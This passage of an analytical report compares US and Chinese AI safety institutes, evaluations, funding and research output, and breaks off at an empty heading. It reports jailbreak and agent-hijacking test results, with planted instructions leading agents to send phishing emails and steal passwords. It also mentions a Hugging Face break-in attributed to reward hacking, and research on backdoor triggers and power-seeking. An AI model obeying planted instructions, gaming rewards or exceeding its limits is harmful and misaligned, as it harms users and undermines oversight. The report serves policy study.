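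The first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, wording that gets a model to drop its refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The testers also tried to hijack agents by planting malicious instructions in their work. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions, and in a simulated setting the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

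The same report covered prices and counted how often the models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In December, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* also measured political content and found that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. These measurements may matter to software buyers but have little to do with catastrophic risk.

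The eight-month gap comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, for which the testers borrowed a method from school examinations. They treated each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The testers found the values of θ and δ that best fitted all the results, giving equal weight to five subjects: cyber, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They then looked for American models of similar ability and compared release dates. On their scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times as high.

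The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, its model looked about as good as American models only two months old. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that were not public. But the figure is an average over five subjects, and the gap varied by subject. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model were within a few points of each other in mathematics, whereas GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent of difficult hacking challenges and DeepSeek's model about 32 per cent. The hacking results are more useful than the average for judging the risk of cyberattacks.

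The most useful report on misuse is NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The testers gave GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them, even when they tried public jailbreaks. They then gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws, without openly malicious framing. It refused none of these, so its safeguards seemed to depend on whether the user sounded malicious.

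GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. The biology test scored willingness and detail but not accuracy, so the results do not show that the model could guide someone through making a pathogen. The safeguards may also be weaker in practice than the test suggests, because the testers left the model's refusals in place and anyone who downloads it can remove them.

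NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which the two institutes named in its title had the model attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models, but the network had no defenders and its designers had built in a route through it. In a separate test on 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

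The institutes published this on July 23, a week after Moonshot AI released the model and four days before it planned to publish the weights. The timing was unusually good for a warning, but neither institute had any power over the Chinese developer.

None of the five reports includes a test of whether a model deceives its operators, resists shutdown or copies itself. A hijacked agent is following an attacker's orders, so a hijacking test is not a test for loss of control, though the two can look alike. CAISI makes the same distinction in its October 2026 guidance.

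CAISI's mandate to assess "adversary" AI invites suspicion that its reports are advertising for American companies, and Lutnick used the first one that way. The later findings are less useful for that purpose. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the public hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. The bias is easier to see in the choice of subject. All five reports assess Chinese models and use American ones for comparison, so readers learn much more about the safeguards on GLM-5.2 than about an American model still in the laboratory.

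### CAISI at the end of 2026

In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). The center received $10 million a year.

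CAISI had also stopped publishing its evaluations. Asia Society cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials told it in June to pause them while the government carried out Trump's executive order. Yet the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are from July, and in August members of Congress began asking why there were no new ones. Either the instruction made an exception for Chinese models or officials enforced it late. The lack of new reports is weak evidence that CAISI has stopped testing, because under the June order it works with the security agencies on classified cyber tests, whose results would not be public.

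Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The story does not describe the White House changing any findings. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress the center's results to please technology companies. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the center influence and money.

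By October the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On October 16 it issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, which are its clearest public work on loss of control. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reproduces the definition of an "SI control incident", an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set on the task or the controls that keep humans in charge. The definition excludes hijacking, because an action prompted by an attacker does not count as uninstructed.

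The July break-in at Hugging Face fits this definition easily, but it might not have had to be reported under California's SB 53. The document also defines near misses and advises developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their controls. It recommends that developers be able to cut an agent off quickly, and that they restart a run only when their leaders are satisfied with the risk assessment. Its ten practices are voluntary. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they draw on the center's experience of testing frontier models securely and include notifying the government.

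The National Law Review calls this the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of AI agents. That can only be true of the United States, because China's CAC had issued its policy on agents in May and China's TC260 had published its detailed advice in September.

### How CnAISDA came about

Chinese scientists became more interested in having a safety institute after the Bletchley summit. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, report that groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed in 2024 to become the country's institute, and that several websites claimed to represent one. A network that included many of the competitors won, so the government did not have to choose among them. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing organisations.

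CnAISDA made its debut at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. Asia Society lists six member institutions:

- Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, led by Xue Lan;
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which co-hosted the launch;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre;
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory;
- CAICT;
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a think tank under the industry ministry.

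CCID differs from the other members because it works mainly on industrial development and has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, as it does for the semiconductor industry's association, or argue for development among members who care more about safety.

Fu Ying, one of CnAISDA's best-known figures along with Xue Lan and Andrew Yao, announced it in Paris and in a newspaper article, although its website did not mention her. She wrote that it had government support, but in June 2025 it was unclear from which ministry. At that time CnAISDA had a Tsinghua address and telephone number but no central laboratory, and apparently no staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute, by comparison, had more than 100 full-time staff.

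CnAISDA set out its aims in a document for the Paris event. It proposed a system of AI safety governance centred on the United Nations, in which national institutes would discuss common risks and share good practice. It wanted scientists and governments to agree on red lines and set "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. It also called for ways to curb the spread of dangerous models and for help for developing countries. The document is stronger on catastrophic risk than the French and Indian announcements of the previous month, neither of which discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control. But its proposals are for the world as a whole, and CnAISDA did not promise to test anything itself.

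### A working institute or China's voice abroad

Singer and colleagues concluded in 2025 that CnAISDA existed mainly to represent China in international discussions, and Asia Society agreed in 2026 that the network itself does not evaluate models. Several details support this view. CnAISDA launched in a foreign capital, and its website seemed to exist only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one, perhaps because its founders were addressing two audiences with different priorities.

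CnAISDA's role abroad is well documented, but its influence within China is unproven. The argument that it has such influence depends on its members. Several of them test models, and its leading figures advise the Chinese government. Singer and colleagues suggest that these people may have influenced what Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 about early warning and emergency response. That is possible, but they give no direct evidence, and Xi's advisers could have taken the idea from China's existing disaster plans.

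Sources also disagree about whether CnAISDA still has that role. In September 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Xi promoted the organization that November, and its headquarters would be in Shanghai. Asia Society, writing after Trump's order of June 2026, still described the organization as proposed and named CnAISDA as CAISI's counterpart in future talks.

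The two bodies would also do different work. An international organization answers to its member states, so it could host debates on AI rules but would be poorly suited to a confidential exchange between Chinese and American testers. It may well take over much of CnAISDA's general diplomacy, though the evidence up to mid-2026 does not show that it had done so.

### China's testers and standard-writers

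CAICT has the longest public record among China's testing bodies. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance that persuades companies to take part. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, companies register their models voluntarily for the 2026 tests, which CAICT runs in June and July before issuing certificates and publicising the results.

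Only four of the 15 coding models that CAICT tested in July 2025 were rated below medium risk. CAICT keeps most of its reported results anonymous, according to ChinAI, while CAISI names every model. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to volunteer, but it also keeps customers from knowing which models to avoid.

On paper, version 2.0 of the benchmark, which includes the frontier risks CAICT added in February 2026, covers loss of control better than CAISI's five reports do, but CAICT has not necessarily tested every category it lists. Its first results for 2026 were about agents that run on personal devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. AI Safety in China noted that the tests planned for the first half of the year covered only some of the new categories. The results published in 2025 were also narrower than the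 2024 benchmark, focusing on invented facts and coding models.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, belongs to the city, not the national government. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs it. The institute appears to evaluate Chinese models, and in early 2026 it released a tool for checking the security of the OpenClaw agent. BAAI has worked with Singapore on red-teaming, which is more technical cooperation than CnAISDA is known to have had. BAAI is on the US Commerce Department's list of restricted entities, which would complicate any work with CAISI.

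The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a risk framework for frontier models, and its director, Zhou Bowen, now has a formal role in writing national standards. On March 20, 2026, TC260 created a working group for AI safety, WG9, with Zhou as chair. Its vice-chairs come from the national network emergency team, CAICT, a research institute of the public security ministry, and a state centre that evaluates information security. The group that previously handled most AI standards also covered subjects such as quantum computing.

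At WG9's first meeting, on March 31, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results. Four days later, TC260 published its priorities for 2026, which include agent safety, guardrails, data protection and chatbots that imitate people but have no separate item on bioweapons or loss of control. WG9's membership matters more for now, because it brings together technical experts and bodies close to the regulators.

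### The two sides in one table

The table treats CnAISDA and CAICT separately, because one is the diplomatic counterpart of CAISI and the other has the best-documented tests.

| | CAISI | CnAISDA | CAICT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Unit of NIST, in the Commerce Department | Network of existing bodies; formal status unknown | Think tank under the industry ministry |
| Staff | Number unknown; small | None of its own apparent in June 2025; unknown since | Number working on AI safety unknown |
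| Access to unreleased models | Yes, through voluntary agreements | None known | Unknown |
| Published tests of loss-of-control behaviour | None in its five reports on Chinese models | None; it does not test | Category added in February 2026; no results by that spring, later results unknown |
| Power to delay a release | None | None | None |

The last row is the same for all three, and Asia Society treats this as the central weakness of both systems. Authority rests with officials who lack the skill to evaluate models, not with the people who understand them. In China, the CAC could refuse a filing but has no publicly known unit specialising in frontier risks. In the United States, a different part of the Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. Lau and colleagues reported on December 1 that a group of business leaders was asking for a general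 power to stop dangerous releases, which was still only a proposal.

The two institutes differ most in their access to developers and government experts. Asia Society found that CAISI's testers work closely with American developers. It saw no similar integration in China, although CnAISDA appears to be on good terms with the leading companies. The Chinese testers also seem to lack CAISI's links to government experts on cyber and biological weapons, so they may be unable to judge whether a model's dangerous-looking answer would work.

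### Existence, capacity and dispersal

A new safety institute does not necessarily add capacity to test AI models. The launch of CnAISDA put China on every list of national safety institutes, but the number of people testing Chinese models stayed the same. In the United States, CAISI lost its director and stopped publishing between July and November 2026, while the number of institutes did not change. A dated test of a named model, with a method that others can check, is better evidence of capacity than the existence of an institute. By this standard, CAISI has shown more capacity than any Chinese state body, mostly on hacking and misuse.

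China does test AI models, although CnAISDA has no laboratory. CAICT released its ratings of 15 Chinese models two months before CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek. Readers who look only for a Chinese equivalent of CAISI can miss this work, so it helps to start from a task, such as testing models for deception, and ask which Chinese body does it.

China has several testers, but they do not necessarily work well together. CAICT rated two coding models as high-risk in 2025, and nothing published shows whether the CAC learned which models they were or asked their developers to change anything. WG9 could give the CAC a standard test for deception or help with bioweapons, and CAICT could run it. Until the CAC makes such a test part of its filing procedure, an alarming result at one Chinese institution need not lead another to act.

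## Public and private money for safety work

CAISI does its testing on about $10 million a year. Western donors give far more than that to AI safety, so most of the American money that outsiders can see is private. Chinese spending is much harder to add up, because the state pays for safety work inside large institutes and universities that do many other things. The United States probably spends more in absolute terms, but the published figures don't show whether it also spends more relative to its investment in AI.

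### What Congress gives CAISI

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for each fiscal year from 2024 through 2026, which ended in September, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over that period, the models CAISI was supposed to test became much more capable.

Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service, quotes the congressional agreement as giving "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million to CAISI. NIST could therefore have given CAISI less than $10 million, but it seems to have given slightly more. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from the agency's budget and policy offices, puts CAISI at $11.0 million and does not explain the extra million.

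The White House asked for $28.0 million for fiscal 2027. Some members of Congress wanted more.

| Sum | What it is | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million a year | CAISI's funding for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Congress approved it |
| $20 million a year | H.R. 9363, a bill to write CAISI into law | A House committee approved the bill in June 2026 |
| $28.0 million | White House request for fiscal 2027 | Congress had not finished the budget by mid-November |
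| $100 million a year | Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate of what CAISI needs | He proposed it as an amendment and withdrew it |

Obernolte, who sponsored H.R. 9363, gave his estimate at a hearing in July, just after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more money, because the people it needs can earn much more at private companies. None of the proposed money had been appropriated by November 12, six weeks into the new fiscal year, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft bill. Counting the request, the bill and the estimate as spending would overstate CAISI's budget by a factor of two to ten.

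The White House request shows that the increase has some priority, because the same budget would cut NIST's laboratory funding by about $115 million. The request is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe. Gates and Szakal list the spread of American AI and "dominance over foreign competitors" as the first purpose of the increase. They then list testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats and studying Chinese models, but not loss of control.

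NIST's overall budget can mislead in another way. Its main research account grew by 46 per cent in fiscal 2026, to $1.25 billion, but $405 million of that total was for projects that members of Congress had picked. Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell by almost 2 per cent.

### Other federal money

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the university research in the United States. Congress agreed on $8.8 billion for it in fiscal 2026, down from $9.1 billion, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. That total covers every field of science and does not show how much goes to AI safety. Someone would have to go through the foundation's awards and decide which ones count as safety work to find that amount.

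Defence and intelligence spending is even harder to see. CAISI's budget leaves out the NSA's classified tests of AI for cyber risks, the Energy Department's tests for nuclear risks and any DARPA research on controlling AI. The visible federal spending is therefore a minimum, and a missing figure for either country does not mean that it spends nothing.

### Western donors

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, which is 25 to 60 times CAISI's budget. The estimate comes from one writer, Nick Corvino, and "Western" includes Britain and the rest of Europe. But even if Americans gave only a fifth of the lowest figure, they would be giving five times what Congress gives CAISI.

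Corvino also predicts that the total will rise well above $1 billion in 2027, as Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public and make more of their staff and investors rich. That forecast depends on share prices, so it does not belong in a total for 2026.

Funding can be hard to assign to one country. The UK government's Alignment Project offers researchers grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in computing credits. The grants are not American state money, but the credits come from the American company AWS and may cost it less than their face value.

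Private giving on this scale is good evidence that some rich Americans worry about catastrophic risk. We can learn little from it about the American government, which could ignore the subject completely without reducing these donations. The donations may even make public spending look less urgent to Congress.

### Why Chinese donors give so little

Corvino writes that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money". In Beijing, he met people who wanted to work on safety full-time and found hardly any jobs. But he gives no total for Chinese safety donations, and EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) points out that the available data do not show how much independent groups receive. He is more convincing on why money is scarce than on how much there is.

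China has 539 billionaires worth $2.2 trillion, and the United States has 989 worth $8.4 trillion, according to the *Forbes* figures that Corvino uses. American billionaires are nearly four times as rich in total, but the gap in charitable giving is much larger. Americans gave $557 billion to charity in 2023, 27 times the roughly $21 billion that Chinese charities received. Companies supplied 77 per cent of the Chinese money, whereas individuals supplied 67 per cent of the American money. It is easier to persuade one rich enthusiast to fund a new and slightly unusual cause such as AI safety than to persuade a company that has to stay on good terms with officials.

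Two laws make this harder. The Charity Law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, a provision that legislators added in 2023, according to EconoTimes. Donors therefore have good reason to choose causes the state already approves of, such as health and education. The Overseas NGO Law of 2016 requires foreign nonprofits either to register an office under police supervision or to work through a Chinese partner. Shawn Shieh, a researcher whom Corvino cites, found that many Chinese nonprofits used to get 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad, but in the years after the law came to get the same share from Chinese sources.

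The lack of private safety money in China is therefore poor evidence of indifference to AI risk. The same laws restrict foreign money for every cause, and Corvino thinks the Chinese government would limit it even if the country's leaders fully accepted the case for AI safety.

There is no figure for Chinese donations to AI safety, but donations to science give a sense of how large they could be. Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to all scientific research in 2023, according to the *Giving China* report cited by EconoTimes. That is about $2.0 billion at 7.2 yuan to the dollar, the July 2023 rate in CSET's *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023). To match the Western estimate, AI safety would need between 12 per cent (low end) and about 30 per cent (high end) of these donations, which would be very surprising for a field with so few independent groups.

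### What the Chinese state pays for

Corvino argues that safety in China is mostly the state's job. Spending on it is hard to count because the state's main safety institutions also do other work. CAICT is a very large think tank. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trains its own models, such as Emu3.5, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has a safety programme but also builds the InternLM family of models. Safety work has to share each institution's budget with other work, and the amount spent on it doesn't appear as a separate sum.

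University spending is just as hard to count. In July 2026, Concordia AI identified 28 key groups in frontier safety research, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes. Much of the university groups' money goes to ordinary salaries, students and computers.

Research grants are easier to trace. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's main funder of basic research, planned to support nearly 70,000 projects in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026). Some probably concern AI safety, but as with the NSF, finding out how many would require sorting the awards by subject.

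A research programme's title is not enough to classify its spending as safety work. The NSFC has a large programme on "explainable and generalizable" AI, and explaining a model's behaviour is an important part of safety research. But CSET's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*, a translation of the programme's 2025 call for proposals, shows that the programme also funds research on generative models and brain-inspired AI, and uses of AI in health and materials science. The aims it lists include new physics models and open scientific databases. Counting the whole programme as safety spending would greatly overstate the amount, though leaving it out would miss some relevant work.

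Shanghai and Beijing also put their own money into safety work. Each city set up an AI safety institute in 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. The Shanghai institute is a partnership between the Shanghai AI Laboratory's governance centre and a city body that tests information security. The Beijing institute's deputy director also runs CAICT's AI research institute. The cost of each institute is unclear, and part of it may well appear in the budgets of these older organisations.

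Shanghai also funds research on large models for artificial general intelligence. According to NYU Shanghai's *2025 STCSM Special Program on Fundamental Research*, a notice to the university's researchers, a team that wins an award must then agree with the Shanghai AI Laboratory on what it will deliver and how the laboratory will judge it. A team that can't agree loses the award, and a team that does excellent work may get more money later. The city could therefore spend more or less than the sum it announces at the start.

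Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told Yicai in September 2026 that funding for AI safety research worldwide was far from enough. He recalled a Berkeley professor asking a meeting in 2023 what share of research money for nuclear power stations goes to safety. Yicai's reporter guessed 95 per cent. Zhang's comments are a reminder that a country could spend more than its rival on AI safety and still spend very little.

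### Company teams and compliance

AI developers may well spend more on safety than governments do, but their spending is the hardest to define. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons reduces the risk of misuse. Training it to follow instructions reliably could reduce the risk of losing control of it, but also makes it a better product, so a company could honestly count the same team's salaries as spending on safety or on product development. Chinese companies have safety teams too. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department. This doesn't show how much ByteDance spends on safety, or that its spending rose, since it may have moved existing staff into the department.

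Chinese companies also pay to comply with the CAC's rules. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a market of vendors who promise to get a product through the government's filing process, and mentions more than 6,000 companies that have been through it. If each spent 100,000 yuan, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be 600 million yuan, or $83 million, more than eight times CAISI's annual budget. Very little of this would pay for work on catastrophic risk, since the filing tests are mainly about content.

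Counting all cybersecurity spending as AI safety money would make the same mistake for the United States. Some of it belongs in the total, such as money for testing whether an AI agent can break into a power grid, but most of it protects computers from ordinary criminals and would be necessary even without frontier AI. A fair count for either country would include only money for studying or preventing a catastrophe that AI could cause.

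### A comparison with numbers

The Chinese figures are not sufficient to calculate a national total under any definition. However, comparing one pair of government programmes shows how much the answer depends on the method.

In the United States, NIST's AI research has at least $55 million for fiscal 2026. In China, according to NYU Shanghai's *2024 NSFC Special Program “Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence”*, an NSFC programme on data science and AI planned to spend 35 million yuan on 10 to 15 projects in 2025 and 2026, an average of 17.5 million yuan a year.

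A wide definition of safety spending includes all of this, even general research on how to measure AI and make it work well, while a narrow one includes only work on catastrophic risk. CAISI's $10 million can serve as the narrow American figure, although some of CAISI's work is about competition with China. The narrow Chinese figure is unknown, so the table gives estimates for one safety project and for five, based on the NSFC programme's average of about 2.5 million yuan per project over two years.

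The market rate is again 7.2 yuan to the dollar. Prices are lower in China, so a yuan buys more there than the market rate implies. The last column assumes that 3.5 yuan buys in China what a dollar buys in the United States.

| Definition | United States, per year | China, per year | US to China, market rate | US to China, purchasing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | $55 million | 17.5 million yuan | 23 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
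| Narrow, one Chinese safety project | $10 million | 1.25 million yuan | 58 to 1 | 28 to 1 |
| Narrow, five Chinese safety projects | $10 million | 6.25 million yuan | 12 to 1 | 6 to 1 |

The ratio of American to Chinese funding ranges from about 6 to 58 for the same two programmes, depending on the assumptions used. Converting at purchasing power roughly halves the ratio, while counting five Chinese projects as safety work instead of one divides it by five. Uncertainty about what the projects study therefore matters more than the choice of exchange rate. Treating the unknown Chinese figure as zero would make the ratio infinite.

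Purchasing power is also not clearly the right measure. It suits salaries, which are lower in China, but not advanced chips, which Chinese researchers cannot buy cheaply and sometimes cannot buy at all.

A rich AI industry can afford more safety work than a poor one, so it makes sense to divide each country's safety spending (S) by its AI investment (I):

relative effort = (S<sub>US</sub> / I<sub>US</sub>) ÷ (S<sub>China</sub> / I<sub>China</sub>)

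A result above 1 means the United States makes the larger effort for its size. The exchange rate does not affect the result, as long as the same rate applies to both China's safety spending and its AI investment.

Comparable investment figures are hard to find. Leia Wang writes in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that the Chinese state committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures over about eighteen months. That money has not necessarily been spent, and the figure leaves out what Chinese companies invest from their own profits. A count of American private investment would measure something quite different.

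There is no good figure for the ratio of American to Chinese AI investment, so it is better to try several. If American investment is ten times China's at market rates, the relative effort is 2.3 under the wide definition. Under the narrow definition, it is 5.8 with one Chinese safety project and 1.2 with five. If American investment is only five times China's, these results double. If it is twenty times China's, they halve, and the narrow result with five Chinese projects falls to 0.6, which puts China ahead.

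The full range is therefore about 0.6 to 12 for this pair of programmes. They are only loosely comparable, since NIST does much of its work in its own laboratories while the NSFC pays outside researchers, and the NSFC's 35 million yuan covers only direct costs. The NSFC also has many other programmes, and including more of them could move the result in either direction. A list of its AI awards sorted by subject would narrow the range more than a better exchange rate would.

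## What researchers in each country study and believe

Papers are easier to classify than grants because anyone can read them and judge whether they concern catastrophic risk. Between 2019 and 2024, American organisations published about 1.7 times as many AI safety papers as Chinese ones, and safety made up about three times as large a share of American AI research as of Chinese AI research. Chinese safety output grew much faster, and by 2026 Chinese groups were studying most of the same dangers as Western ones. Researchers' beliefs are harder to determine because most of the evidence comes from a few famous people.

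### Concordia's count of Chinese papers

Concordia AI keeps a public database of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) recorded nearly 15 papers a month over the six months to spring 2024, up from 6 a month over the previous seven months.

To enter the database, a paper or preprint must have a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and study either large models or AI models for scientific research. Concordia excludes studies of smaller models, military uses, and the protection of data and model weights from theft. The count is therefore much narrower than one based on the word *anquan*, but it still includes some work on present harms, such as detecting deepfakes and watermarking model output.

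Concordia also lists the main research groups. It assumes that a paper's last two or three authors guided the work, and it counts a group if one of its researchers had that role on at least three papers in a year. Eleven groups qualified in 2024, most of them at universities such as Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. The previous list had 13, but Concordia then tightened its criteria, so the lower number does not mean that the field shrank. By July 2026 the list had grown to 28.

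A group's nationality can be unclear. One of the eleven belonged to Microsoft Research Asia, the Beijing laboratory of an American company. Another belonged to ByteDance, a Chinese company, but the researchers who did the safety work were in the United States.

The American podcaster Nathan Labenz, who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, reports in *Nathan Goes to China* that the database was growing by 50 to 60 papers a month by the middle of that year. This is three to four times the rate of spring 2024. Measured from Concordia's figure of 6 papers a month, the rate has risen eight- to tenfold since 2023. Labenz puts the rise at more than tenfold because he starts from "a couple of papers a month". ChinaTalk reported that the Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for about one paper in ten.

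Labenz guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. China has caught up if the true number is near 50, but is still several times behind if it is a few hundred. Concordia's database covers only China, so it cannot show which is right. Concordia also trains and advises people in the Chinese field, which gives it some incentive to show growth, though outsiders can check its list paper by paper.

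### Both countries by one method

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, counts papers from every country in the same way. It trained a machine-learning model to pick out AI safety articles from a large collection of research, and it credits an article to a country if at least one author works for an organisation there. An article by authors in Boston and Beijing therefore counts once for each country. The table combines figures from ETO's *AI safety* with ETO's totals for all AI research, and each share is the first divided by the second.

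| 2019–2024 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety articles | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| All AI articles | 261,681 | 459,932 |
| Safety articles as a share of all AI articles | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Growth in safety articles | 66% | 365% |
| Growth in all AI articles | 35% | 119% |
| Citations per safety article | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| Articles among the most-cited tenth in AI safety | 1,643 | 916 |

The United States published 75 per cent more articles on AI safety than China. Because China publishes far more about AI in general, safety's share of all AI research is three times as large in the United States. The number of articles is the better guide to how much each country has added to knowledge of AI safety, but the share reflects priorities more closely, and by that measure Chinese researchers gave the subject much less attention.

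Japan and India also have low safety shares, at 1.6 and 1.2 per cent by the same calculation, compared with 3.2 per cent for Britain and 3.9 per cent for Germany. A low share does not necessarily show indifference to catastrophic risk. China does a great deal of applied AI research, and ETO lists the State Grid Corporation, which runs most of the country's power network, among the ten companies that publish most on AI. Research on using AI to forecast electricity demand, for example, lowers China's safety share even if the engineers doing it have taken no position on catastrophic risk.

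The gap was also closing quickly, which the six-year totals do not show. If each country's output had grown at a constant annual rate, ETO's figures would imply about 2,500 American safety articles in 2024 and about 2,100 Chinese ones, a lead of less than 20 per cent. The American share would have fallen from more than four times China's in 2019 to about two and a half times in 2024. These estimates are rough because safety research jumped in 2023 instead of growing smoothly.

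The main weakness of ETO's count is its definition of AI safety, which also covers security and related concerns. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* calls the definition "very broad" and warns that the model sometimes picks out articles that do not belong. Concordia's rate in spring 2024 works out to about 180 Chinese papers a year, while ETO's Chinese total averages more than 1,100. ETO's ten most prolific companies in AI safety include the German engineering company Robert Bosch but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, so the count mostly measures something other than attention to catastrophic risk.

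ETO also leaves out articles published only in Chinese. This lowers the counts of both Chinese safety articles and Chinese AI articles overall, so it could raise or lower safety's share of the total.

Comparing different editions of ETO's data is riskier still. American authors contributed to 58 per cent of the most-cited safety articles in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, 44 per cent in the next edition and 30 per cent in the latest. These figures are not directly comparable because the periods differ, and ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains that the latest edition uses more accurate records of where authors work. China's figure fell only slightly, from 20 to 18 to 16 per cent, so the editions do not show Chinese researchers overtaking those in other countries.

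### What Chinese groups work on

In 2024 the most common subject in Concordia's database was alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. Many other papers dealt with robustness, or how well a model's safeguards withstand attack. Researchers at Peking University and WeChat, for example, planted hidden triggers in AI shopping agents that made them misbehave when a trigger appeared. A Tsinghua group built a team of chatbots that worked together to get past the safeguards of a multi-agent system.

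Some groups in China had already begun testing for catastrophic risks. Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and the University of Science and Technology of China wrote a set of tests for the misuse of AI in chemistry. Tianjin University tested models for power-seeking, a tendency to gather more resources or influence than a task needs. The Shanghai AI Laboratory included questions on biological and chemical harm in its tests, and wrote a separate set on whether models respect Chinese values such as harmony. By the end of 2024, Concordia AI had recorded more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations.

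Chinese researchers later took up newer subjects. In early 2025 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* covered Chinese papers on superalignment, the problem of keeping systems aligned when they are more capable than the people supervising them. A later issue that year described work on making protein models safer. These models are trained on biological data and can help design new proteins, which could include toxins as well as drugs. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, the team concluded that no patch would remove the problem, because developers always train models towards an imperfect measure of what they want. OpenAI named reward hacking as a main cause of the break-in at Hugging Face.

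Interpretability was the clearest gap in Chinese safety research in 2024. Concordia found much less work on it than on other subjects, partly because its database excluded work on small models, which interpretability researchers often used. By 2026 Chinese groups were publishing on it more often. Labenz mentions one paper on finding the circuits responsible for a model's safe behaviour and another on how a model's statements about right and wrong differ from its internal representations of them.

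### A Chinese experiment on self-replication

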